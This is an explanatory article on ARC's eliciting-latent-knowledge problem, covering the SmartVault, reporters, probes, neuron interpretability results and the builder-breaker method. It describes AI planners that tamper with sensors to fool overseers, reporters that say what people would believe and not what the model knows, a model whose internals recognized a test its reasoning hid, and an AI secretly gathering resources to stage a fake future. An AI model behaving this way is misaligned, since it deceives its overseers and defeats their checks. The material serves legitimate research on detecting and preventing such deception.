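# Eliciting latent knowledge: reading a model's internals or training it to report

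## The problem: a model that knows more than it reports

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check themselves. It is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* on behalf of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. The knowledge is "latent" because it is inside the model and shapes its outputs without appearing in them.

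Before the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its report, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long studied how to match an AI's concepts to human ones, and ARC credits them for it. ARC's report restated the problem for models trained from data, and it prompted much outside work. In early 2022, ARC ran a prize competition for solutions, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000.

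### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues build their discussion around an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. It has far too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate by hand, so an AI system operates them. The owner watches the room through a camera.

The system's central component is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People judge whether the result looks good in samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to forecast their judgments. A planner searches many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted footage scores best.

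This arrangement lets the vault defeat a robber with a plan that no person could understand, because people only have to judge the outcome. But they judge it from camera footage. An action sequence that keeps the diamond on its pedestal produces the same footage as one that swaps in a convincing fake or feeds the camera a false picture, and nothing leads the planner to prefer the plan that protects the diamond. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a popular retelling, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The thief could succeed without outwitting the AI, because training rewarded the system for footage that people liked, and a plan that helps the thief with the tape earns the same reward as one that stops him.

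More cameras would help up to a point, but ARC objects that a capable enough planner may find a way around any fixed set of sensors. A human guard who checks in person is also a sensor, and in the worst case the system could incapacitate the guard and forge the guard's report. ARC also dislikes that the owner would end up buying more and more equipment to protect the diamond from the security system. The owner could refuse to use plans that nobody understands, but if such plans work very well, somebody else will probably use them.

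ARC's alternative starts from the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a complicated break-in, because the robber has tampered with the camera, then something in its computation must depend on the tampering. Otherwise the forecast would have been wrong. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but one informal sign they give is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and the model predicts well because of this tracking. Knowing in this sense doesn't require awareness or intent.

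### Adding a reporter

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its weights, and the intermediate results it computes for a particular input are its activations. Together, weights and activations make up the model's internals. To train a network, engineers define a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are on the training examples. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually for a new task.

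Most of the predictor's computation works out what is happening in the vault, and a final stage, called an output head, turns the result into video. ARC proposes adding a second head, the reporter, which uses the same internal state to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answered honestly, people could reject every plan for which the answer was no, even if they didn't understand how the robber got in.

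ARC also requires that the model with its reporter run about as fast as the original, do the original task about as well, and need only a similar amount of computation to train. Otherwise, developers under competitive pressure would have a reason to leave the reporter out.

Nobody can supply correct answers to the questions that matter most, so ARC's baseline strategy is to train the reporter only on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything by watching the video. The AI may sometimes try to tamper with a sensor, but only in ways that are obvious to a viewer. People answer questions about these episodes and train the reporter to give the same answers, hoping that it will also answer the hard questions honestly. This hope is reasonable because the predictor already tracks the diamond, and putting that information into words may well be the most natural way for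 the reporter to answer.

### Two reporters with the same training record

To test the hope, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables connected by arrows. An arrow from "rain" to "wet grass" means that the chance of wet grass depends on whether it rained. Inference is the calculation of how probable each value of the unknown variables is, given the values of the known ones.

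Real networks are much messier than this picture. ARC uses it anyway because it wants a method that works however the predictor reasons, and such a method must also work in this simple case.

In this picture, the people who label the training data also have a Bayes net, but a different one from the predictor's. Theirs might contain a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what occupies that point.

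ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator. It searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond and answers with the human option that covers that location, regardless of what the camera shows.

ARC fears a reporter it calls the human simulator. This reporter takes only the footage, the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor, simulates the inference a person would make from them, and reports that person's conclusion. The predictor may track the diamond perfectly, but the human simulator doesn't use that information.

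Christiano and colleagues also write both reporters as short programs for a toy universe, Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. The inhabitants see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid, and they think in terms of objects that move or stay still. The predictor reasons about individual cells. Let *w* be a possible history of all the cells, and let $P_{AI}(w)$ be the probability that the predictor gives it. For a question *q*, such as whether a certain object is at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the probability of every history in which the cells really do form that object:

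$$D(q)=\sum_{w} P_{AI}(w)\,\mathbf{1}[q \text{ is true in } w]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the object is there and 0 if not. The human simulator first reduces each history to what an inhabitant would observe, $o(w)$, and then substitutes the inhabitant's own estimate, $P_H$:

$$S(q)=\sum_{w} P_{AI}(w)\,P_H(q \mid o(w))$$

*S* depends on the cells only through $o(w)$. Two histories that look the same to an inhabitant therefore contribute the same answer, even if the object is present in only one of them.

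Back in the vault, the table gives each reporter's answer to the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| Case | What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Nobody breaks in | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Easy | A robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Easy | A robber takes it after clumsily covering the lens | An obviously fake picture | No | No |
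| Hard | A robber takes it after flawless tampering | Diamond on the pedestal | No | **Yes** |

The baseline strategy can train only on easy cases, because the people labeling them have to be sure of the answers. The two reporters give the same answers on those cases and so have the same loss, which means the training data does not determine which one gradient descent will produce.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse by favouring the human simulator. If a labeller misses one theft and writes "yes", the human simulator copies the mistake, while training penalizes the direct translator for disagreeing. ARC mostly sets this aside because it sees several ways to reduce errors, including penalizing only answers that people confidently judge to be worse than an alternative, and training an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be wrong. ARC considers it a harder problem that, even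 with perfect labels, the two would still score equally well.

None of this proves that the baseline would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which reporter training would find. But if training found the human simulator, the owner would be no better off than without a reporter, because the simulator would report nothing wrong with any plan that fooled a person watching the video.

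*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) extends the distinction from the diamond example to language models, whose internal features may track the truth while training fits their outputs to what an evaluator can observe. A similar gap already appears in audits. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an audit in which the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 indicated that it recognized a likely test, which its written reasoning never mentioned.

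### Two routes to an honest answer

There are broadly two ways to recover the missing knowledge. One is interpretability, which means examining the model's internals to find out what it knows. In the simplest case, a researcher finds one neuron (a single unit of the network) whose activation is high when the diamond is in the vault and low when it is gone, even if the camera shows otherwise. The researcher can then read the neuron instead of asking the model.

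The training-objective route is to choose the data, the loss or some added penalty so that training itself produces an honest reporter. Here the simple case is to fine-tune the model to answer questions about the diamond. Since easy questions alone leave the two reporters tied, the developer may add a regularizer, a term that penalizes some property of the model besides wrong answers. Training then minimizes

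$$\text{loss on the answers} + \lambda \times \text{penalty},$$

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. With the answers tied, the reporter with the lower penalty wins. The penalty might fall on complexity, for instance, or on the time taken to compute an answer. The difficulty is to find a property that the human simulator always has more of.

The original problem remains when a researcher reads a neuron. A neuron that tracks whether a person would think the diamond is there behaves exactly like one that tracks whether it is there, in every case the researcher can check. This is part of why ARC regards reading a model's internals and training it to report as closely related.

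Much of the recent experimental work combines elements of both by using probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property, such as truth or deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), researchers feed a factual statement to a language model as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They record the activations at one layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply, then train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell which instruction came before. They leave out the last five tokens so that the classifier cannot simply detect whether the finished statement is true.

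In its simplest form a probe computes little more than a weighted sum. The linear version in *Telling FIBS* (2026) gives a layer's activations *h* the score

$$s = \frac{w \cdot h}{\kappa} + b,$$

where κ is a fixed scale and training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. So a probe has a training loss of its own, as a reporter does, but it reads the model's internals and leaves the model's behaviour alone.

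### Which questions count

ARC restricts itself to "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous right answer, such as whether the diamond is in the room. This excludes questions like whether it is still the same diamond after someone has replaced its carbon atoms one by one over many years, and ARC would not count a strange answer to that as a failure.

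A question may have an unambiguous answer that people cannot check. In the comments under the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, Xu explains that whether the room contains a diamond is a fact about the world, even if a fake stone or tiny robots that filter what people see would prevent anyone from checking. Cotra adds that people may be unable to understand the robber's technique, as long as they can understand the outcome.

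Narrow questions can cover a lot, because they include questions about why something looks normal. Christiano and colleagues imagine that Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris". If a tiny machine had replaced the relevant part of Bob's brain and produced the word, it would be plainly false that he answered because he learned it in school. But if Alice asks for a random number, Bob says "7", and tiny machines have influenced the choice, ARC would accept "randomness" as an answer, because people have no fuller explanation for the number that the machines could make false.

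Some readers doubted that ARC could reliably separate unambiguous cases from ambiguous ones. Charlie Steiner objected in the same thread that human judgments depend on the details of how humans model the world, so a system under pressure to score well could seek out the cases where those details matter. ARC conceded that it had no precise definition of "unambiguous", but replied that it did not yet need one because the known methods fail in cases that nobody finds ambiguous. That reply is fair as long as the methods keep failing in such cases. Assessing a method that failed only in borderline cases would require a sharper definition, though ARC would count such a method as real progress.

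ARC also thinks that narrow answers might be enough for safety. If people can confirm that they are alive, well and free to go on learning, they can leave the harder questions about what they want to their future selves. But ARC admits that if an advertisement were designed to change a person's values over five years, by means the person could not recognize, every narrow question might still have a reassuring and truthful answer. ARC hopes to deal with such manipulation separately. Its tentative idea is to compare the many ways a person's views could have developed and distrust the rare ones.

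## Why ARC let either route count as a solution

In one appendix, ARC states the problem without the vault, in terms that fit almost any trained network. Christiano and colleagues start from the system a developer would train without worrying about honesty, which they call the unaligned benchmark. It has an architecture $M_\theta$ (where θ is all its weights), a loss $\mathcal{L}(M_\theta)$, and an optimization algorithm that finds weights θ* with low loss. The loss might measure how badly the network predicts video, or it might come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and receives a reward.

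A solution consists of a modified architecture $M_\theta^+$ and a way to train it. The modified network takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs as before, and can then answer a question *Q* in natural language. Besides its limits on resource use and performance, ARC requires only that when the network answers *Q* with *A*, it does not unambiguously "know" that another answer, *A′*, is better.

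A reporter can meet that condition and still give a wrong answer. If the predictor fails to foresee a theft, the reporter can answer that the diamond is safe and still meet the condition, because the predictor had no knowledge of the theft to report.

Since ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, people have to judge each case. ARC lists several signs that together make a strong case that a model did know better:

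- *A* and *A′* are very different answers.
- The fact in question has effects that people can observe and roughly understand.
- The model can predict how people talk about the fact, even in hypothetical cases.
- The model's prediction scores much better on this occasion than it would have if *A* had been right.

As an example of the last of these, suppose the predictor forecasts a faint flicker on the screen when a robber swaps the video feed. That forecast would have scored badly if nobody had swapped the feed. ARC doesn't treat the signs as necessary, and it doesn't know how to test for them in an arbitrary network.

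The problem statement doesn't restrict how a solution gets at the model's knowledge. An engineer could modify the architecture by finding a neuron that tracks the diamond and connecting it to a small module that prints "yes" or "no", or modify the training procedure by fine-tuning the network on well-chosen questions. ARC would judge either solution by whether its answers met the same condition.

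The statement does lean towards training in one respect. The network itself has to produce the answers, using about as much compute as the benchmark, so a team of researchers who spent a month on every question would not qualify. Interpretability can therefore count as a solution only once it has been made into a method that runs alongside the model and adds little compute. ARC's two examples of a modified procedure both involve a new loss, which the developer applies either from the start or in fine-tuning after ordinary training.

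### Where the framing came from

Earlier researchers had mostly asked for a mapping between two models of the world, regardless of who or what found it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called this problem ontology identification. People define their goals in terms of their own model of the world, and someone has to translate those goals into the terms of the AI's model. The first write-up that ARC knows of, *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems*, proposed matching the states of one model to states of the other that behave in the same way. Christiano and colleagues object that, to a human observer, a vault with perfectly forged sensor readings behaves just like a safe vault, so its best match is "the diamond is safe" and not "the sensors show a safe diamond". This is the human simulator's mistake, even though the method compares the structure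 of two models and doesn't train on human answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* discusses essentially the same failure, with people pressing buttons to label the training cases. Yudkowsky was mostly concerned that the system observes a person's button presses, so the best possible predictor of the labels will always model the person. ARC focuses on the tie that remains even when every label is correct. John Wentworth's "pointers problem" is to find which functions of which variables in the world, or in another world model, correspond to the hidden variables in an agent's own model. ARC considers this essentially the same problem as ontology identification.

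Christiano's 2021 post on teaching models to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers focused on a different worry. A good predictor must already contain a model of people, because people are part of the world it predicts, and a reporter could reuse that model to predict what a person would answer. ARC later moved this worry to an appendix. A reporter that couldn't reuse the predictor's model of people could still learn its own, and might still be simpler than an honest reporter.

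ARC considered calling its report "narrow ontology identification". It chose the broader name "eliciting latent knowledge" partly because nobody can specify exactly when a network contains a "world model" that it reasons with. Assuming a world model in the problem statement would have excluded networks that store knowledge in another form.

### The argument that the routes are closely related

ARC gives its argument in a short appendix on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. The appendix leaves some steps of the argument implicit.

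Suppose a researcher concludes that a certain neuron is active when the diamond is in the vault. That conclusion gives a rule for turning the predictor's internal state into a claim in human terms, which is also what a reporter does. If $z(x)$ is the predictor's internal state on input *x*, then interpreting the internals and training a reporter are both ways to search for a function $r(q, z(x))$ that answers question *q*.

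Many possible reporters give the same answers wherever people can check them. If nobody can check the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 combinations of answers are possible, and all of them fit the evidence. Most of these reporters are absurd, like ARC's example of one that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it answers "banana". ARC expects ordinary methods of favoring simple rules to remove the absurd ones but leave both the direct translator and the human simulator.

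Choosing between them therefore requires evidence beyond correct answers. ARC thinks this evidence is likely to include consistency checks between the interpretations of different parts of the model. For instance, people believe that objects usually stay where they are, so if a reporter gives a block's location at one moment, it should usually give the same location at the next.

The choice will probably also require structural judgments about whether a concept is present in the predictor or was invented by the interpretation. For example, the predictor might have one neuron for "diamond in the room at ten minutes" and another for "diamond in the room at eleven minutes", with a large weight between them. The predictor's own wiring would then explain why the answers about those two times agree. A human simulator's answers would also agree, but only because it searches for a story that a person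 would find consistent.

ARC treats such checks and judgments as regularizers. In symbols, the chosen reporter is

$$r^*=\arg\min_r\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,q)}\big[\ell\big(r(q,z(x)),\,a(x,q)\big)\big]+\lambda\,R(r,M).$$

The first term is the average loss on cases that people can check, where $a(x,q)$ is the human answer and ℓ measures how bad the reporter's answer is compared with it. The penalty *R* has to depend on the predictor *M* as well as on the reporter, because the same reporter could read a concept from one predictor and invent it for another.

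Now let $L_D$ and $L_S$ be the answer losses of the direct translator and the human simulator, and $R_D$ and $R_S$ their penalties. The direct translator wins when

$$\lambda\,(R_S-R_D) > L_D-L_S.$$

The right-hand side is zero with perfect labels and positive when labeling mistakes favor the simulator, so the penalty has to outweigh those mistakes. For this reason, ARC expects a good penalty to tolerate some labeling errors, and it looked for the penalty first.

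If *R* could be written out in full, the whole expression could serve as a training objective for gradient descent to minimize. An automated interpretability tool could use the same expression to rank candidate readings of the network. Without a full definition of *R*, people would have only a collection of ad hoc methods, with no assurance that they would keep working in more powerful models. ARC therefore concludes that the two routes are extremely closely related.

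Christiano and colleagues think a difference in method matters more. ARC wants a solution that works however the predictor reasons, whereas interpretability researchers usually study existing networks and hope to extend their understanding as models improve.

### One neuron, or a translation larger than the model

The two routes are easiest to compare when a single neuron carries the answer. A researcher can check the neurons one at a time, or a developer can train a reporter constrained to use very few of them. With thirty labeled cases, half with the diamond present and half without, an unrelated neuron that matches each label with probability one half would match all thirty about once in a billion times. Even in a network with 300,000 neurons, both methods will almost certainly discard every such neuron.

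Both will also keep a neuron that tracks whether a viewer would *think* the diamond is there. ARC suggests researchers might rule it out by looking at how it relates to other neurons. For instance, a neuron for the viewer's opinion should depend on the neurons that represent the predicted footage, while a neuron for the diamond should help determine that footage.

In ARC's hard cases, a familiar human concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals. At worst, specifying that function takes more information than specifying the predictor. This could happen in Conway's Game of Life, where ARC's predictor needs the three rules that decide whether a cell lives or dies and a probability for each starting position. The inhabitants talk about objects, such as one that moves diagonally. To find that object among the cells, the direct translator has to store its exact pattern. If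 the pattern covers a million cells, the translator needs roughly a million entries. The inhabitants' own theory of how the object moves hardly grows with the size of the pattern.

Someone searching for a reporter of that size, by hand or by gradient descent, could easily build the structure they are looking for instead of finding it in the predictor. If the search produced a human simulator, someone who inspected it would find variables for diamonds and robbers that behave as expected, and might conclude that the predictor represents the world in those terms.

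ARC didn't claim that real models would turn out this way. It wrote in 2021 that researchers could recognize some of the computation in large language models, but that a lot of it was unrecognizable. The models might mostly use human concepts, or they might become harder to understand as they passed human ability. ARC also described people who expected the problem to be easy in practice, perhaps because interpretability would work and a serious mismatch in concepts would never arise. In 2026, several groups published evidence that bears on this expectation.

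### What researchers found when they returned to single neurons

For years, many interpretability researchers had avoided studying single neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known such neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts because those concepts rarely interfere with each other. Researchers therefore turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders, separate networks that convert a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

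Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to establish the older view, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading. On a second look, the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that appear to mix concepts have expanded from one concept to related ones in this way. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

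The main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation, which are counted separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an earlier project of Cammarata's at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but the commentator thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

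Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL itself. The margin of error for that sample is about four percentage points, so luck can't explain the rise, though a looser standard might explain some of it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

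Other work supports the same conclusion without relying on that definition. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) showed that a language model's own neurons give as sparse a description of its computation as the features from a sparse autoencoder. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that short descriptions fit neurons well and that people can predict when the neurons will fire. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second use for "tornado", which a quick audit could easily miss.

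In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a team at Anthropic (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studied both what activates neurons and how neurons affect the output. Each neuron in the relevant layers adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers read. The team switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers to test what those vectors contribute. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, so making the model get a fact wrong required changing many of them, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

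Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes the name "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The name doesn't appear in an automated description of when the neuron activates, so anyone who relied on that description would have misunderstood the neuron, even though it is readable.

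Researchers still disagree about whether neurons are mixed. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* continues to treat them as mixed because each contributes to several features depending on the context. This is compatible with the Anthropic result, which concerns unrelated contributions made at the same time, but it means a researcher who wants to know what a neuron is doing may also have to look at the context.

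In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) also compared the two routes on detecting harmful text, a task that people can label. They picked neurons by looking at what activates them and what they contribute, with no further training or labels. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, so training has an advantage where reliable labels exist.

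The same work includes a real case of latent knowledge. Most of the methods the researchers tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it without removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how the methods did this.

Together these results make ARC's hard case look less likely in current models. Cammarata reports similar findings in models with up to trillions of parameters and thinks larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize. If so, that counts against ARC's worry that models would become harder to understand as they improved.

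But readable parts don't guarantee a simple translation. In the Game of Life, every variable in the predictor is fully readable, since a cell is either alive or dead, but it is hard to know which huge arrangements of cells make up an object. A language model whose neurons each had one clear job would present the same difficulty if "the diamond is gone" depended on thousands of them together. Nanda similarly says in the Hindustan Times article that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

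The findings about facts are encouraging because the neurons involved made sense to the researchers. However, researchers studying how a model recalls a known fact can tell which concepts are related to it, whereas in ARC's hard case nobody knows what happened in the vault. Researchers also choose a neuron's description to fit examples that people can judge. An audit could therefore give the same description to a neuron that tracks whether the diamond is in the vault and one that tracks whether a viewer thinks it is, and count each as having one main function.

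### What the argument takes for granted

ARC's conclusion depends on somebody being able to write out the checks in full, which ARC had not done in 2021. Human beliefs contain mistakes, so a consistency check has to tolerate some disagreement without becoming trivial, and Christiano and colleagues weren't sure that consistency should be defined in terms of probabilities. They postponed the question because they didn't know how to build a working algorithm even with a perfect check.

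Researchers can make progress in interpretability without such a formula. Cammarata recognized the V-shape neuron by looking at a familiar grid of images and wondering for a few seconds what they had in common. ARC imagines a larger case, in which aliens give humanity the code of the simulation it lives in and a way to watch it run. People might work out within a few years which parts of the code correspond to familiar things, because the right answer would "click into place". But ARC also wanted an account of how people would recognize the right correspondence for any model, so that they could turn it into a loss. If people can recognize the correspondence but can't explain how, they may be able to read a model's internals without knowing how to train it to report what it knows.

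The checks also have to work when a search optimizes against them. Suppose a faulty reporter has one chance in a thousand of passing a check by luck. A researcher who tries ten faulty reporters has about a 1% chance of accepting one, while an automated search through 10,000 of them will almost certainly find one that passes. Gradient descent is an even harder test, because each step moves the reporter towards whatever passes. Automated interpretability tools also search through many candidates, so ARC's comparison holds better for them than for a person who weighs a few.

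Whether training can change the predictor also matters. ARC's problem statement allows a developer to train the whole network on a new loss from the start, so gradient descent could alter the internals that a check examines. This problem doesn't arise when a researcher interprets a finished model or a developer trains a reporter on top of a frozen one. Experiments that use lie detectors as training signals are directly relevant to this problem.

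Finally, the two routes have to require similar resources. Cammarata argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts of interest, because each explanation constrains the ones around it. Interpretability would then take a lot of work at first but little for each later question. ARC allows only a small increase in the resources needed for training, but it doesn't count the years people might spend studying a model, because it never expects them to do so. It wants to be convinced that the study would succeed, and then to use a training loss instead of the study. Without such a loss, people would have to repeat the study for every new model.

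## The builder-breaker game and the objections to it

ARC tests its ideas on paper, in a game between two imaginary players. A builder proposes a method for training an honest reporter, and a breaker looks for a situation in which the method would fail.

Christiano had described an earlier version of the method in *My research methodology* (2021). In one of its stories, an AI that makes plans to win human approval secretly gathers resources and uses them to stage a fake future that looks better than any real one. Christiano didn't know if or when that would happen, but saw nothing known about the world that contradicted the story. That was enough for Christiano to conclude that human feedback can't handle the worst plausible situation, and to look for another algorithm.

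### How a round works

Christiano and colleagues divide each round into five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which is a possible world where the strategy might fail. It specifies how the predictor reasons internally and how the people who label the data reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that world.
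4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can reply that the scenario is implausible. This may mean asking for more details until a contradiction appears, or arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the reply succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case. If it fails, the builder can often try to improve the desired reporter, perhaps with ideas from the bad one, before having to propose a new strategy. ARC hopes to end up with a strategy that nobody can break, which would then be ready for experiments. A test case that defeats every strategy and makes ARC doubt that ELK is possible would also be a useful result.

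The breaker only has to specify the details of the imagined world that matter, which don't include, for example, who is president. The builder can't win by calling the test case unlikely, because the case only has to be logically consistent and physically possible. But the builder may focus on the case the breaker has chosen. If the predictor in that case is a Bayes net, a strategy that works for a Bayes net wins the round, and the breaker can then propose a messier predictor.

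ARC doesn't expect messiness to make honest reporting easier, though it might let methods work in larger models before they fail. As a caricature, a method that fails once a Bayes net has a billion parameters might work in a messy network with up to a trillion, because most of those parameters wouldn't belong to one unified model.

Both players usually begin with rough ideas. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of strategies, and the builder adds details only if that proves difficult. ARC compares this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because they expect they could formalize it. If a counterexample turns out to be hard to make precise, ARC takes that as a sign that it trusted its intuitions too much.

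To win, the breaker has to show that the trained model gave a bad answer despite knowing better, which involves three claims:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The model's answer is unambiguously wrong. This usually means that the question concerns something concrete and that the case is a typical one, such as a thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake.
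- The model knows that its answer is wrong. The clearest evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

Suppose the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because the vault's own plan puts a convincing fake on the pedestal. If the predictor can also predict how people use phrases like "still in the room", then the answer "yes, the diamond is still in the room" meets all three conditions.

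### Getting labels from people who know more

In the baseline strategy, the labels come from people who see only the actions and the footage. The builder's next three proposals all try to get labels from someone who knows more.

In the first, a trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the episode. The operator knows whether they hacked the camera, so these labels cover tampering that an observer would miss.

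ARC imagines a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, checks them, and finds nothing wrong. An observer who thought of three flaws at random would include flaw 9 3% of the time, so a reporter that imitated observers would get most of these episodes wrong. A direct translator would get them right whenever the predictor had inferred what the operator did.

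The breaker replies with a more thorough human simulator, which checks for all hundred flaws. Perfect inference would take too much computation, but this reporter only has to make the best inference it can from the predicted footage. If the predictor correctly forecast that the footage would look normal, it must have identified the flaw the operator used, so the reporter can identify it too. If the predictor missed the flaw, the direct translator will also answer wrongly. The two reporters give the same answers in both cases, so the training data again favors neither.

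The two reporters give different answers when the AI exploits something that no human knows. ARC's example is a fact about transistors that lets a harmless-looking series of actions corrupt a computer's memory. The thorough simulator reasons only with human concepts, so it reports no tampering. In effect, it predicts the answer of an operator who took those actions by chance and is as surprised by the result as the observer.

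So the builder tries to improve what people know. ARC uses "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. AI assistants could speed this up, and the operator could then use the new knowledge to tamper in ways nobody could have thought of before.

The assistants might be untrustworthy too. Several proposals, including debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, try to avoid this by training AIs only on tasks that can be split repeatedly until a person can check the smallest parts. ARC assumes that these proposals work. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to them, and thought the most severe difficulties were those that would remain even if the proposals succeeded.

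The breaker replies that gradient descent built the predictor's knowledge, and nothing guarantees that science can acquire the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. ARC compares a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation to train. Since ARC allows only a little more computation than the original system needed, people may have to stop learning before they catch up with the predictor. The bad reporter then does its best inference with the most advanced human understanding that could be reached within that limit.

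This counterexample depends on the budget, because ARC expects that people could understand the missing facts given enough time or AI help. ARC also accepts that a builder might defeat the counterexample by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Alternatively, the builder might ask about particular experiments, each time asking whether people could have learned a fact from that experiment, and find a contradiction in the answers of a breaker who always says "no". In 2021 ARC didn't see how a builder would do either.

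If gradient descent learns so efficiently, people might use it to improve their own understanding. This is the idea behind imitative generalization, which ARC considers even more speculative. Researchers consider possible changes *c* to a person's model of the world, and train a network to predict what forecasts the person would make after adopting each one. They then search for

$$c^*=\arg\max_c\big[\log P(\text{data}\mid\text{a person who has adopted }c)+\log P_H(c)\big].$$

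The first term rewards changes that help the person predict the footage, and the second penalizes changes the person considers improbable. The person uses the new model to operate the vault and label the results, with help from AI assistants because the best change may be too large for anyone to understand alone.

The builder hopes that the search will add knowledge about transistors and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the model that predicts best might not contain those concepts, or it might keep the words and change what they refer to. The second could be worse because people might not notice. Either form of this ontology mismatch could leave people able to make excellent forecasts of the footage but unable to label anything else.

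The standard example of such a mismatch is an AI that represents the world as atoms while people think of it as solid objects. ARC finds this example useful but doesn't think such a deep difference in physics is very likely. An AI might also predict society using principles that don't refer to any individual's beliefs or desires. ARC worries most about messy mismatches, in which people have no good words for the AI's concepts, which are neither more detailed nor more general than human ones.

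The third proposal therefore leaves people with an excellent model of the world, but they can't find the diamond in that model. They still need to translate it, even though it is now nominally their own.

### Why better data did not settle the matter

The three bad reporters follow the same pattern. Let *B* be the model of the world used by whoever provides the labels, and let $o(w)$ be the actions and footage in a possible history *w*. The bad reporter answers

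$$S_B(q)=\sum_w P_{AI}(w)\,P_B(q\mid o(w)).$$

If *B* is an ordinary observer's model, this is the original human simulator. When the builder finds better-informed labelers, the breaker sets *B* to their model. The direct translator can do better only on cases where the label reflects something the predictor knows but careful inference with *B* would miss. If the breaker can stipulate that the inference is always good enough, the training data contains no such cases.

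Better labels still help, because each new bad reporter answers correctly in more situations than the last. With an operator's labels, the vault's owner would learn about every trick that a clever human could have spotted. The remaining failures involve knowledge beyond *B*, and how often they matter depends on how much more the predictor knows than the people and their assistants.

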